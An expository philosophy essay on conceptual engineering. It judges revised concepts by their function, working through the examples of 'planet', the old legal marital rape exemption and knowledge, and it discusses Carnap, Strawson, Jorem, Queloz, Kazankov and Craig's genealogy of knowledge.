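# Judging engineered concepts by their function

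## Judging a revised concept by what it is for

Conceptual engineering is the work of assessing the concepts people think with and designing better ones. The name is fairly recent, but philosophers have long proposed changes to how we think about truth, knowledge or justice. In the introduction to *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020), edited by Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, Herman Cappelen includes three activities under the name: assessing the devices with which we represent the world, proposing improvements to them, and trying to put the improvements into practice. A concept may need this attention because it leads people to reason badly, undermines a moral or political value, hinders a science, or has an incoherent or incomplete meaning. An engineer who finds such a defect can keep the concept as it is, improve it, drop it, or replace it for certain purposes only.

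Philosophers disagree about what a concept is, but the disagreement matters little here. David Plunkett, Cappelen's co-author in that introduction, takes concepts to be constituents of thoughts. Jorem (2022), in *The good, the bad and the insignificant*, assumes only that concepts are the sort of thing words can mean, so that using a concept means using some expression with that meaning. A word can therefore stay the same while the concept it expresses changes. In 2006, for example, the International Astronomical Union gave "planet" an explicit definition that excluded Pluto, and astronomers now use the word to express a different concept.

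A counterexample can refute an analysis of a concept without refuting a proposal to revise it. A philosopher who analyses knowledge tries to state what our present concept covers. Suppose she says that knowledge is justified true belief. A critic then describes a man who reads the correct time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. His belief about the time is justified and true, yet most of us would deny that he knows it. Such cases, called Gettier cases after Edmund Gettier, refute the analysis. But someone who proposes that we *use* "knowledge" for justified true belief from now on can accept the stopped clock as a case where the new concept differs from the old. Since counterexamples of this kind can't test a revision, we need another way to tell a good revision from a bad or pointless one.

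### Carnap and Strawson

An early dispute over that test took place in 1963, in a volume of essays on the work of the logical empiricist Rudolf Carnap. Carnap had recommended a method he called explication, which replaces an inexact concept (the explicandum) with a more precise one (the explicatum). He set four requirements for the new concept. It must be similar enough to the old one that we can use it in most of the same cases. It must have explicit rules of use. It must be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that it helps us to state many general laws or theorems. And it should be simple. His example was replacing "warmer", in the sense of how things feel, with "temperature". The two are similar because what feels warmer usually has the higher temperature. Thermometers supply the rules of use, and temperature appears in simple laws such as the one relating the pressure and volume of a gas.

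P. F. Strawson, a leading Oxford philosopher of ordinary language, objected that explication of this sort is "utterly irrelevant" to someone puzzled by the concepts of daily life. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. He wrote that to lay down rules for an exact scientific concept is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject".

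Commentators often take the objection no further. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, argues that this underrates it, and he reconstructs the reasoning behind it. Strawson had in mind problems in which an argument looks sound but its conclusion looks unacceptable. In Pinder's example, a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and we have no reason to say that just one of them is mistaken. So the plate is neither warm nor cold, nor has any property of that kind. If we replace "warm" and "cold" with "temperature", the argument fails, because a thermometer settles the matter and at least one of the two is wrong. But the original puzzle remains. Showing that someone is wrong about the temperature does not show that someone is wrong about the warmth, and it does not explain why the first argument seemed so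 good.

On Pinder's diagnosis, the puzzle arises because we perhaps use "warm" for two purposes, to track a property of the plate and to report how it feels, whereas we use "temperature" only for the first. The puzzle cannot arise for a concept with only that one purpose, but for the same reason its disappearance explains nothing. Strawson himself made the general point that the sort of concept people use depends partly on what they want to do with it. He thought scientific concepts could not replace everyday ones in the kitchen and the law courts, because people there do things with words that scientists do not.

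Carnap's reply was also about purpose. He wrote that an explicatum "is to be used for the same purpose as the explicandum". He compared natural language to a crude pocketknife, useful for a hundred jobs, and a constructed concept to a special tool such as the microtome, which cuts very thin slices of tissue. No one, he argued, would accuse a bacteriologist with a microtome of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly. Patrick Maher, who otherwise defends explication, points out that the comparison fails because Strawson's puzzled inquirer wants to understand the use of the pocketknife itself, a problem the bacteriologist never had.

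Both men judge a replacement by whether it serves the purpose of what it replaces, but they disagree about which purpose that is. Carnap's formula does not settle this, because in his own simile the old tool has a hundred purposes and the new one serves only one of them. Each man may be right about his own case. As Pinder observes, the astronomers who redefined "planet" wanted a principled way to sort celestial bodies. They were not trying to resolve puzzlement about the everyday concept, and it would be odd to criticize them for not doing so. The same replacement can succeed for one inquirer and change the subject for another, so the charge of changing the subject is neither true nor false until someone specifies what the inquirer wanted the concept for.

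Strawson's objection is also narrower than its most quoted lines suggest. It applies to replacing the old concept with one built for science. When a philosopher instead builds a precise concept that stays close to the old one, Strawson allowed that this might help, though he thought the main task was to explain how the two are related. Maher adds that a philosopher can start from a vague claim, such as that something both F and G confirms the law that all F are G, prove or disprove a precise counterpart, and then argue by analogy back to the original. Pinder accepts that this can be illuminating, but notes that it requires both concepts to stay in use. Anyone judging a revision should therefore ask whether its author means the new concept to supplement the old one or replace it, since replacement is a much larger claim and needs a fuller defence.

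### Two conditions on success

Jorem turns the shared premise into a general account of success. A piece of conceptual engineering succeeds, he proposes, only if it meets two conditions:

(Goodness) The engineered concept is good by the standards that apply to it; it is useful, say, or benign.

(Limits) The revision does not go so far that it merely changes the subject, or undermines legitimate purposes for having the old concept.

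He takes both to be necessary but does not claim that together they are enough, since a concept that nobody adopts has arguably not yet succeeded either. The two are also independent. If someone revised our concept of desire until it had the same content as our concept of belief, the result would be a good concept, since we already have it and know that it is good. But the revision would achieve nothing, and it would leave us without a concept of desire.

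The conditions do not specify which standards apply to a given concept or how far a revision can go. On what Jorem calls the functional approach, both depend on what people use the concept for. The functions a concept *is to* perform help determine the standards by which we call it good. A revision goes too far if the new concept can no longer perform the functions that the old one *already* performs.

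The case for the first of these claims rests on a contrast between the concepts "electron" and "table". Some philosophers hold that a concept should "carve nature at its joints", meaning that it should mark a division that exists whether or not anyone draws it. "Electron" plausibly does this, which is part of what makes it a good concept. "Table" does it very badly, since tables come in any material and almost any shape, and no law of nature concerns them as such. Yet nobody thinks the concept of a table needs repair. According to Jorem, this is because the standard is fair for "electron", which we use to explain and predict, but we don't use "table" for anything that would justify applying it. He makes the same point about exactness. Sciences advance through exact, quantitative concepts, but we get along well enough with vague ones such as "bald" and "friendship".

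This is an inference to the best explanation, as Jorem says himself, so its strength depends on how weak the rival explanations are. One rival is that the standard depends on the subject matter, so that we ask for natural divisions among electrons, which belong to nature, but not among tables, which people make. An example of Pinder's counts against this. A physicist who has replaced "warmer" with "temperature" in her theory may still use "warmer" at dinner to compare the potatoes with the carrots. The warmth of vegetables is as natural a matter at the table as in the laboratory, so the demand for exactness changes because she is using the concept for a different purpose.

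For the second claim, Jorem compares two proposals about knowledge. The first would apply "knowledge" to every belief, and the second would apply it to all and only justified true beliefs. Both depart from our current concept, but the first is silly while the second is at least worth discussing. The difference is that we use the concept, among other things, to commend the standing of someone's belief. This praise would be worthless if every belief counted as knowledge, but we could go on praising much as before if justified true beliefs counted, and cases like the stopped clock are rare anyway.

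The explanation is a good one, but it relies on a function that everyone is happy to keep. We also use the concept of knowledge to put people down ("And what do *you* know about that?"), and it would be strange to require a revised concept to do that equally well. Jorem raises this difficulty himself. So we have to select among a concept's functions, and philosophers also disagree about how much of what the old concept did a new one must still do.

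### Why precision and consistency are not enough

One could try to judge engineered concepts without considering their functions. On this view, precise concepts are better than vague ones and consistent concepts are better than inconsistent ones, so an engineer can improve a concept by removing vagueness and contradictions without asking what people use it for. Kevin Scharp has come close to saying this. In *Replacing Truth* (2013), he proposed two new concepts to replace the concept of truth, which he takes to be inconsistent and to generate paradoxes. He restricted the replacement to contexts where avoiding paradox is the main concern. In later writings, he recommends that philosophers generally treat their theories as systems of measurement, modeled on the measurement of length and weight, with a fully consistent conceptual scheme as the ideal.

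Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, replies with the concept of a person. The ordinary concept is vague. It combines self-consciousness, agency and a title to respect, all of which come in degrees, and it is unclear how it bears on questions such as abortion. Some philosophers, including Michael Tooley, have tried to give it a definite boundary so that we can reason systematically about who counts as a person. Suppose that infanticide is permissible under the sharpened concept in circumstances where it is abhorrent under the ordinary one. We would then need a reason to act on the new verdict, and the new concept's greater precision would hardly be enough. Queloz borrows Wittgenstein's image of someone who wants to cut bread and asks for a bread knife. That person would not be grateful for a razor blade just because it is sharper.

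A defender of Tooley might protest that the aim was to change our judgements, and that a feeling of revulsion may be just the sort of thing that needs correcting. Queloz concedes that a notable difference in our judgements is arguably the point of such a revision. The example therefore shows that the concept's sharpness cannot be the reason for adopting it, but not that the sharpened concept is wrong. A good reason would have to concern what we want a concept of a person for, and the defender would have to say what that is. The astronomers had such a reason for making their concept of a planet more precise. They had found Eris, a body more massive than Pluto, and needed a definition to decide whether it was a tenth planet, which they could not tell with the old concept.

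Consistency is no better as a general aim, and Queloz argues that it can even do harm. Liberty and equality conflict, since beyond a certain point we get more of one only by giving up some of the other. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed to define liberty as an equally distributed right so that the two values could no longer conflict. Bernard Williams answered that people care about liberty because they ultimately do not want to be in someone else's power, and that redefining the word does not change this concern. If he is right, the concern will still conflict with the concern for equality, and Dworkin's concepts would be worse despite being more consistent, because they would make the conflict harder to see. This conclusion depends on Williams's claim about what people care about. A follower of Dworkin may dispute that claim, but the dispute would itself be about what the concept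 of liberty is for.

The defender of theoretical virtue still seems to be right in some fields. In logic and formal semantics, the mathematical study of meaning, a concept that produces contradictions is a bad concept, and nobody asks for a further reason. Queloz agrees, and he allows that Scharp's two concepts of truth could well be the ones to use in the theoretical contexts for which Scharp first designed them. He explains that people in these fields already want consistency and precision. They used the old concept with the same aim as the engineer, so there is arguably no authority problem, which is Queloz's name for the problem of showing people why they should let an engineered concept guide their thought and conduct. These fields still fit the rule that a concept should be judged by what it is for, because in logic concepts are for achieving consistency.

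### The order of work

Judging a concept by its function takes several steps, each relying on the one before. The first is to decide what "function" means. It could mean the effect that explains why people still have the concept, the effect its designer intended, or the effect its users need today. These may differ, and a critic who switches between them can make almost any revision look like a success. The second step is to find the function that the particular concept has in the chosen sense, which requires evidence about its users and their circumstances. The third is to ask whether that function is worth serving, since people use concepts to belittle and exclude as well as to inform.

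If the function is worth serving, the engineer has to write it down as a test that specifies who will use the concept, for what need, in which circumstances, with what effect, and compared with which alternative. Without the comparison, even a poor concept may pass, since almost any concept is of some use to somebody. Finally, the engineer has to check the new concept against the old one to see what has been lost. "Temperature" passes every test a physicist would think to set. But people also say "warm" to report how a plate feels, and only someone who remembered this would notice that "temperature" doesn't serve that use.

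## Deciding what counts as a concept's function

Philosophers have defined "function" in several precise ways, mostly in debates about biology and artefacts. Two of Jorem's examples are good test cases for these definitions.

One example is the concept of a planet that astronomers used before 2006. It applied to nine objects in the solar system, so one of its uses was to pick out a property that those nine shared. The new definition excludes Pluto, which has not cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit, so people can no longer use "planet" to pick out the nine. Jorem still thinks the revision is acceptable.

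The other is a legal concept of rape that exempted husbands. Jorem cites a 1972 American legal reference work, according to which a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife even if he forced her. By using this concept, courts shielded offenders from punishment. Our present concept makes no exception for marriage, so courts can't use it that way. The purpose of the change was to end that use.

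Anyone who thinks a revised concept must do what the old one did has to explain why these two uses don't count. One possible reply is that they were never functions. As the philosopher Michael Prinzing puts it, "All functions are uses; but not all uses are functions." This reply works only if there is a sense of "function" that excludes the right uses.

### The plain sense and the selection problem

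In the plain sense, which Jorem favours, a function of a concept is anything people use it for. The philosopher Jennifer Nado also suggests that having a function is just having a property of the form "is used by x for y". This sense is clear but very broad. People use the concept of knowledge to mark someone as a good source of information, which the philosopher Edward Craig took to be the concept's point. They also use it to admit mistakes ("I should have known better") and to claim standing in an argument ("I don't just believe it, I *know* it"). All of these are functions in the plain sense, as are picking out the nine objects and shielding husbands.

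Jorem calls the resulting difficulty the selection problem. Some functions are harmful, and others don't affect whether a revision is good, so an engineer needs a principled way to select among them. The harm need not be moral. If journalists think that being objective means giving both sides equal room, their concept may make it harder for them to identify and report facts. Insignificant functions are even easier to find. People once used the concept of a fish to class whales with cod, and nobody asks zoologists to restore that use. Almost any change in what a concept applies to will end some use of this kind, so requiring engineers to preserve every function would rule out nearly all revision.

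One might object that "picking out nine objects" is an artificial description of what astronomers were doing. They were trying to classify the bodies that orbit the sun, and there happened to be nine that they called planets. Jorem grants that such objections are fair. The narrower senses of function are attempts to turn this objection into a rule.

### Cappelen's dilemma

One such rule would count only what people do with a concept every time they use it. It excludes both test cases. An astronomer who discusses planets around another star is not picking out our own nine, and a court that convicts a stranger of rape is not shielding a husband. But the rule also excludes the functions that conceptual engineers most want to keep. Someone who says "Knowledge has great value" is not marking anyone as a good source of information. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, designs concepts of causation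 for finding relationships we could use to control things. But when we ask whether an asteroid killed off the dinosaurs, we are arguably not looking for anything we could use in that way.

Herman Cappelen draws a sceptical conclusion from the variety of uses. He raises a dilemma that Queloz calls the function specification problem. We can say that the function of the concept of a tiger is to let us think and talk about tigers, which is true across contexts but uninformative. Or we can name a more interesting effect, but using a concept has countless effects that vary with context, so choosing one looks arbitrary.

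A trivial function doesn't help us judge a revision. Suppose a new concept of knowledge must still denote knowledge. If this means that it must have exactly the same content as the old concept, no revision is allowed. If it means that the new concept must denote something that deserves the name "knowledge", we need to know what deserves the name, which is what we wanted to learn from the function.

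The other half of the dilemma is weaker, because an effect can be a thing's function without being more regular than its other effects. A heart makes a noise as reliably as it pumps blood, yet biologists say that only the pumping is its function. They have a reason for ranking the effects. Choosing among a concept's effects would be arbitrary only if there were no such reason for concepts, and each of the remaining senses of function provides a possible one.

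### Selected effects

Pumping blood, unlike making a noise, helps explain why hearts still exist. Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan built theories of function on this kind of explanation. Millikan's theory applies to anything that arises by copying, including genes, mass-produced goods and ways of speaking that people pick up from one another. If things that share a copied feature survive or spread partly because of what the feature does, then doing that is the feature's proper function. People also copy concepts from one another. They have kept the concept of causation and dropped that of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. A concept's selected-effect function is whatever it enabled people to do that explains why they still have it. This effect does not have to be one that anyone intended, and it does not have to occur every time someone uses the concept.

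Mona Simion has stated the idea in three clauses, which Queloz quotes. Something of type T has the function of producing an effect E in a system S if:

1. things of type T produced E in the past;
2. producing E benefited S, or its ancestors, in some way;
3. the fact that it did so helps to explain why T exists in S.

The benefit can be epistemic rather than biological. Suppose Craig is right that speakers in the past used the concept of knowledge to mark good informants. If this brought them true beliefs, and they kept the concept and taught it to their children partly for that reason, then marking good informants is a selected-effect function of the concept.

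This sense works well for "planet". As Jorem points out, astronomers had the concept before anyone discovered Pluto, and the discovery presumably did nothing to help it survive, so covering nine things isn't why people kept it.

With the legal concept of rape, the result is the opposite. Men who had forced their wives to have sex, or might do so, had an interest in avoiding punishment, and this could explain why the law kept the exemption for husbands. Simion's second clause can be met even if society as a whole did not benefit, because it does not specify how widely the benefit must spread. If S is the group of men who made and applied the law, the exemption plausibly did benefit them. Jorem does not claim to have proved this historical hypothesis, and notes that "an explanation is no justification". But if it is true, shielding husbands was a function of the concept in the same sense that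 pumping blood is a function of the heart.

Jorem accepts that selected effects tend to be worth having, since people are less likely to keep a concept that does nothing for them. Queloz objects that an engineer who relies on them alone will be too conservative. Present users may no longer care about an effect that once helped a concept spread, or some may want to end it. He cites J. L. Austin's remark that our common words embody "all the distinctions men have found worth drawing". A radical feminist such as Catharine MacKinnon is unlikely to conclude that we should fit our concepts even more closely to men's ends. Queloz adds that the history of selection can be short and can include criticism. If people kept a concept because it helped them expose an injustice, exposing injustice is one of its selected-effect functions, and an engineer could strengthen that function.

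It can also be hard to find out what these functions are. We may have the concept of insanity because it identifies a condition that harms the person who has it, or because, as Michel Foucault's work suggests, it helps the rest of us confine people we don't want around. Jorem sees no clear way to decide between such explanations, and he doubts that an engineer needs to. If we already know that a concept lets us do something valuable, we can judge revisions by how well they let us do it, whatever the concept's history.

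### Designed functions and Simion and Kelp's test

A fork can kill someone, but that is not its function, because nobody makes forks for killing. This suggests counting only designed functions, the effects that a concept's maker intends it to have. This again gives the right result for "planet", since nobody designed the concept to pick out nine objects. Jorem thinks it also excludes shielding husbands, because people did not construct the concept of rape to protect offenders. That seems right about the concept in general but not obviously about the exemption for husbands, since whoever first ruled that a husband could not be guilty presumably meant husbands to escape punishment. Jorem accepts that people can design concepts with malicious intent.

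Most concepts had no designer. The concepts of knowledge and causation probably developed among people who needed to survive and cooperate and who never thought about concepts as such. Even if someone did design them, we have no record of what they intended.

An engineered concept has a designer, who can usually tell us what it is for. Simion and Kelp (2020) base their account of success on this in *Conceptual Innovation, Function First*. They want engineers to spend less effort on repairing defective concepts and more on introducing new ones, and they argue that such work is possible and not distinctively hard. The engineer gives a concept a designed function, then introduces it among competing concepts. She succeeds when the designed function becomes a selected-effect function, meaning that people keep the concept because it does what she intended.

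This condition requires more than popularity. For example, the term "philosophical zombie", which David Chalmers made famous, refers to an imagined creature that is physically just like one of us but has no conscious experience. Philosophers use it to argue that consciousness is not physical. If they had adopted the term only because it is catchy and Chalmers is well known, it would have spread without succeeding in Simion and Kelp's sense, because its usefulness in the argument would not explain why anyone uses it.

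A concept that meets the condition may still be a bad one. A legislator might write the marital exemption to shield husbands, and successors might keep it for a century for the same reason. The concept then persists because of its designed function, so the legislator has succeeded completely. A concept that would have helped everyone, however, fails the test if nobody adopts it. Simion and Kelp say explicitly that success in their sense need not make the world a better place. The condition measures whether people have taken up a concept for the reason its designer intended, which is only weak evidence that they were right to. The evidence is better when the people who keep the concept also bear its harms, but the harms of the exemption fell on wives.

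Bueno, in *Conceptual engineering*, makes a different objection. He argues that the appeal to selected effects leaves Simion and Kelp without a specific mechanism for producing new concepts. He proposes one, the refinement of existing concepts, which operates independently of functions, and illustrates it with cases from mathematics, logic and the sciences. The objection has some force against a programme that prescribes innovation, since knowing that a successful concept will persist because of its intended effect does not help anyone to invent it. It has much less force against the condition as a test of success, because such a test need not explain how to produce a successful concept. An engineer who refines a concept in Bueno's way will still have to say whether the refined concept is better than the old one, and for what purpose.

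### System functions

Robert Cummins wanted a notion of function that did not depend on history or intention. In his example, we explain how an assembly line can produce a commodity by describing what each worker and machine contributes. These contributions are their functions, regardless of how the workers and machines came to be there. Similarly, a concept's system function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. Sally Haslanger uses this notion to study concepts such as marriage, which she says has different functions in social, legal and religious systems.

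Jorem replies that it's much harder to say what these systems do than what an assembly line does. Haslanger does not specify the functions of the concept of marriage in each system, and we cannot work them out until we know which capacity of the system we want to explain.

The function of the concept "planet" depends heavily on which system and capacity we choose. If we want to explain how schools taught every child the same list of planets, picking out exactly nine objects was a system function of the old concept, since the list depended on it. If we want to explain how astronomers study the formation of solar systems, it probably wasn't one. Both explanations are legitimate, and Cummins's definition does not determine which one an engineer should care about.

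A concept's system functions can be harmful. Jorem observes that legal systems have a capacity for oppression, among others. Relative to that capacity, shielding husbands was clearly a system function of the old legal concept. Haslanger may well welcome this result, since a critic of marriage or the law needs to know what a concept contributes to an unjust system. But she will then use the finding as a reason to change the concept, not as a standard for its replacement.

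### What moves people to keep an expression

The most recent proposal, in Kazankov's doctoral dissertation *On What Matters in Assessing Concepts* (2025), is that a concept's function depends on its users' present motives. Kazankov imagines a community that coined the word "afterlife" and kept it because it eased their fear of death. Therapy then frees them all from that fear. They keep the word, but now for its promise that someone will reward good deeds and punish bad ones after death. On the historical senses of function, "afterlife" is still for giving comfort, so a soothing but unjust picture of the next life would suit it best. Kazankov finds this implausible because the community no longer needs comfort.

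He proposes that an expression has the function of producing certain effects, relative to a group of users, if two conditions hold. The effects must be ones that the expression has, could have or purports to have. Producing them must also help satisfy the concerns central to the group's motivation, perhaps an unconscious one, for keeping the expression. We find the central concerns by asking whether members of the group would use the expression much less if they lost a given concern or discovered that the expression could not serve it. For example, people use rulers to measure things and sometimes to scrape off dust. Few would throw their rulers away if dust stopped bothering them, but many might if they no longer had anything to measure.

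Kazankov includes merely purported effects because people sometimes keep a word for the sake of something it cannot do. He follows the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who argues that many educated English speakers once used "race" to track inherited essences that were supposed to explain people's moral and intellectual traits. Such essences don't exist, so tracking them can't be a selected effect. Yet we would struggle to explain why those speakers used the word as they did without mentioning what they believed they were tracking.

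His proposal also answers Cappelen. People asked why they own books will not give equal weight to reading them and propping doors open with them, and Kazankov sees no reason to value all of a word's uses equally either. We can also give a more informative account of the function of "food" than that it is for talking about food. We use the word to track things that we can consume and that give us the energy we need to live. People may still disagree about exactly what such a description covers or which part of it matters most, but Kazankov argues that when they do, they usually assume a rough agreement about what the word is for.

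This is a good reply as long as his questions about what people would do have definite answers. For "water" he can rely on common knowledge of human needs. He says that for a contested word, philosophers will have to draw on the work of historians, anthropologists and others who study its users. Some communities may share no central motive, in which case the word has different functions for different groups.

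Kazankov's test applies to both "planet" and the legal concept of rape, though neither is among his examples. Astronomers kept using the word "planet" after it stopped covering nine objects, which is good evidence that covering those nine was never central to their reasons for keeping it. The legal case is less straightforward, because his definition concerns expressions. Lawyers who no longer cared about protecting husbands would still have needed the word "rape" for other assaults, so we have to ask why they kept using it with a meaning that exempted husbands. For those who would have given up the exemption once they no longer cared about protecting husbands, protecting husbands was its function. Kazankov would not see this as a defect in his account, because he wants a definition that lets critics identify objectionable functions, such as those of his examples "hysteria" and "welfare queen".

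### Why no definition makes the selection

The table sets out what each sense implies about the two test cases.

| Sense of "function" | What makes an effect a function | Picking out nine objects ("planet" before 2006) | Shielding husbands (the old legal concept of rape) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | People use the concept for it | Yes | Yes |
| Stable | People do it whenever they use the concept | No | No |
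| Selected effect | It helps to explain why people still have the concept | No | Yes, if the offenders' interest explains why the exemption lasted |
| Designed | The concept's maker intends it | No | Yes, if the author of the exemption intended it |
| System | It contributes to a capacity of a larger system | Depends on the system and capacity | Yes, relative to the law's capacity to oppress |
| Motivating (Kazankov) | It is central to why a group keeps the expression | No, for astronomers | Yes, for anyone who kept the exemption for that reason |

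Only the stable sense excludes both the insignificant function and the harmful one, and it does so by excluding nearly everything else. Several other senses exclude the insignificant function but keep the harmful one. Jorem concludes that no technical sense solves the selection problem. His general reason is that philosophers developed the notions of selected effect and system function to explain things, such as why we have hearts or how a factory works. An effect can explain why a concept exists, or how an institution works, whether or not anyone ought to want it. So after establishing that something is a function in one of these senses, we still have to ask whether it is worth serving.

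A concept's use can also matter even if it doesn't explain why the concept survived. Suppose historians proved that marking good informants played no part in the survival of the concept of knowledge. Marking good informants would then not be a selected-effect function of the concept, but we would hardly accept an engineered concept of knowledge that was useless for that purpose.

Jorem bases his conclusion on a survey of the senses of "function" available at the time, so he has not shown that a better one is impossible. Kazankov's later sense does not select among effects either, though he did not intend it to. One could also define "function" so that only effects people have good reason to want count. Queloz's concern-based functions partly fit this definition, and other philosophers have defended openly normative functions. But anyone who adopts such a definition must evaluate an effect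 before calling it a function, so they still have to select among effects themselves.

### Doing without a theory of functions

Some philosophers infer that we should stop looking for the right sense of "function". Riggs (2021), in *Deflating the functional turn in conceptual engineering*, argues that his colleagues use functions for too many different purposes. They use them to explain what people disagree about when they argue over how to use a word, to say when two concepts are about the same thing, and to help decide which concepts we should use. He holds that neither selected effects nor system functions suit many of these tasks, and he doubts that any other kind of function would do much better.

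When two people argue about whether Pluto is a planet, they may really be arguing about how to use the word "planet". To understand their dispute, we need to know what they have in mind, but few people have any view about the history that explains why we have the concept. One could say that their remarks concern the concept's function without their realizing it, but Riggs answers that this would leave their state of mind unexplained.

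Two communities might think about water in the same way and apply their words for it to the same stuff, even though those words have different histories. If function determined which concept people have, and function depended on history, the two communities would have different concepts of water. Riggs thinks nobody should accept this.

Riggs thinks that when we speak of the point or function of a concept, we are usually just directing attention to "what matters in a given inquiry", which changes from one inquiry to another. He still allows that functions may explain some things. For example, he leaves room for Simion and Kelp to define their kind of success in terms of selected effects. Nado reaches a similar position by declining to choose among theories of function, writing that "neutrality on the nature of function is here not only permissible, but appropriate". On her view, an engineer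 needs to know what people use a concept for, and can find that out without a theory of what functions are.

If the function is whatever matters in the inquiry, an engineer could declare that what matters is the thing her concept happens to do well. A technical definition would not prevent this, since she could choose the sense of "function" that suited her concept, or the system that made its effects look important. But she is constrained by having to state the purpose openly before judging the concept, and to defend it to people who may not share it. If Kazankov is right that groups of speakers have fairly stable priorities, she can also be wrong about what matters to them.

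A judge of concepts can therefore still do most of what she set out to do. Jorem thinks it is enough that some of a concept's functions help determine what a successful revision must be like. We have to work out which ones case by case. Before 2006, astronomers used the concept of a planet to classify the bodies that orbit the sun, and they had good reason to keep doing so, but no reason to insist that there be nine planets. Prosecutors used the old concept of rape to try people for forcing others into sex. That purpose was worth keeping, and a concept that also protects wives serves it better. The judge should also list shielding husbands as a function of the old concept and say why she rejects it. If she defined "function" so that this didn't count, she would leave out the main thing wrong with the old concept.

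The technical senses still help her predict how people will respond to a revision. Kazankov points out that it is usually harder to change what people value a word for than to persuade them that a new definition would serve the same values better. Astronomers who wanted a principled classification could accept losing Pluto as a planet to get one. But a legislator who keeps the marital exemption to protect husbands will not abandon it just because it is shown to be badly drafted.

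## Finding the need a concept answers

An engineer who starts from what people use a concept for has to find out what that is. Watching people helps less with knowledge, truth or justice than with rulers, because people do so many things with these concepts and seldom notice what they would lose without them. In *The Practical Origins of Ideas*, Queloz (2021) recommends a method he calls pragmatic genealogy, which tells a partly fictional, partly historical story about why people would form an abstract idea. The genealogy is needs-based, since the story starts from something people need. An archaeologist works out the purpose of a puzzling object in a similar way, by imagining the lives of the people who used it and asking what difference it could have made to them.

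The genealogist does four things:

1. She picks a need that almost any human group has, and imagines a simple community whose members have it. Philosophers call this imagined setting a state of nature.
2. She asks what concept would help these people to meet the need, and describes it.
3. She works out how the concept would have to change, first because of problems that arise within the simple community, and then because of further needs, including some that only particular societies have.
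4. She compares the result with the concept we actually use.

The choice of a need in the first step can look arbitrary. Queloz (2021), in *When Genealogy Is Called For*, a chapter of the same book, accepts this and says that the rest of the story has to justify the choice. If the story ends with something very like our concept, we have some reason to think it answers the needs in the story. If the story ends with something else, the genealogist may have picked the wrong need or left one out. Our concept may also have features that meet no need, which an engineer would want to know.

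### Craig on knowledge

Edward Craig worked through these steps for the concept of knowledge in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990). He drew on Bernard Williams's observation that philosophers usually think about knowledge as examiners, who already have the answer and ask whether someone else knows it. In the stopped clock case, for example, we know the correct time and ask whether the man looking at the clock knows it too. In ordinary life we are more often inquirers, who lack the answer and want to find someone who has it.

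Craig imagines a small community of people who talk, cooperate, have different skills and depend on one another for information. Suppose one of them needs to find out whether a bear has gone into a cave. She has her own eyes, memory and reasoning, but she can't be everywhere, and someone else may have been watching the cave. She needs to pick out a person who will tell her the truth about it. Craig hypothesizes that the concept of knowledge answers this need to identify good informants.

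Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, set out what the first concept would have to include. They call a person who falls under it a protoknower. A protoknower is as likely to be right about the question as the inquirer's present needs require. He is honest, and he can get her to believe his answer. She can reach him here and now, understand him, and recognize him as a good informant. She needs him because she can't check the answer directly, so she has to recognize him by some visible property that reliably goes with being right. When the question is whether a tiger is approaching the village, that property might be sitting at the top of a tree. Craig did not intend these features as a definition. Typical cases have all of them, but people can still use the concept when some are missing.

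This concept of protoknowledge is very different from our concept of knowledge. It depends on who is asking, so a man can be a protoknower for an inquirer who speaks his language but not for one who doesn't. People apply it only to others. It includes people who are right by luck, and it excludes people who refuse to talk. In *Genealogy and Knowledge-First Epistemology* (2018), Queloz illustrates this last difference with Luigi, who won't tell anyone where he buried Mario's body and so is not a protoknower, although by our concept he knows where it is.

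Craig explains these differences by a process he calls objectivisation, which occurs as people share information more widely. Kusch and McKenna identify several changes in this process. When people hear someone ask who knows the answer, they begin to check whether they themselves have the signs of a good informant, and so they apply the concept to themselves. They also begin to recommend informants to each other. I may be content to ask a man who is usually right about which berries are safe, but a mother feeding a small child will want someone better. If I tell her that he "knows", my recommendation helps her only if he is good enough for her purposes. As people recommend informants to more and more people, the standard rises until it would satisfy even a very demanding inquirer, who would not accept someone who was right by luck.

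Two further changes make the concept depend less on any particular conversation. First, people start to treat a recommendation as a sign of a good informant, so they will say that someone knows even when they can see none of the original signs. Second, when people act as a group, each member often needs only that someone in the group has the information, even if she could not get it from him herself. By the end, the concept applies to anyone who is very reliably right about the question, whoever is asking, so it covers Luigi but not the man with the stopped clock.

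Queloz argues that much the same pressure acts on most concepts. A hungry person could begin with a concept of whatever will feed her here and now, given her present strength. It would help her to also recognize what will feed her tomorrow, or what her mother could reach but she can't. To direct other people to food, or follow their directions, she needs a concept that does not depend on anyone's particular situation. Even if she only wants to exploit other people, she has to understand their situations.

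Craig argues that the concept at the end of the story matches ours in surprising detail. Philosophers have held that a knower must have good reasons, or use a reliable method, or stand in the right causal relation to the fact. According to Kusch and McKenna, Craig's model partly supports all of these theories, which conflict only when their defenders generalize too far. A good informant usually has each of these properties, so each theory fits many cases. But none of the properties is quite what the inquirer is looking for, so each theory also has counterexamples. Craig also uses the model to explain why standards for knowledge vary with the situation, and why we hesitate to say that someone knows her lottery ticket will lose.

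The derivation is also a reply to Cappelen's complaint that any general statement of a concept's function is trivial. It would be trivial to say that we have a concept of knowledge because there is knowledge in the world and we need to notice it. But as Queloz points out, Craig does not assume that need. He derives it from the more basic need to find out what is going on around us, and the derivation is informative because it could have failed.

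### Williams on truthfulness

Craig assumes that the people in his imagined community are willing to help each other find the truth. Bernard Williams thought this willingness needed explaining, and he tried to explain it in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). In his state of nature, too, people gain by pooling information, since each of them is sometimes in a position to see what the others can't. The pool is of little use unless people take the trouble to get things right and say what they believe. The group therefore needs its members to have two dispositions, which Williams calls accuracy and sincerity.

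So far these dispositions are only means to an end, and Williams argues that they could not survive if people saw them that way. If I regard telling the truth as only a useful arrangement, I have no reason not to lie when a lie would profit me and no one would find out, and I can still use what everyone else contributes. Others can reason the same way, so none of us can trust anyone just when it matters. Truthfulness makes a difference only if it gives people a reason to act against their own advantage, and it does this if they value it for its own sake.

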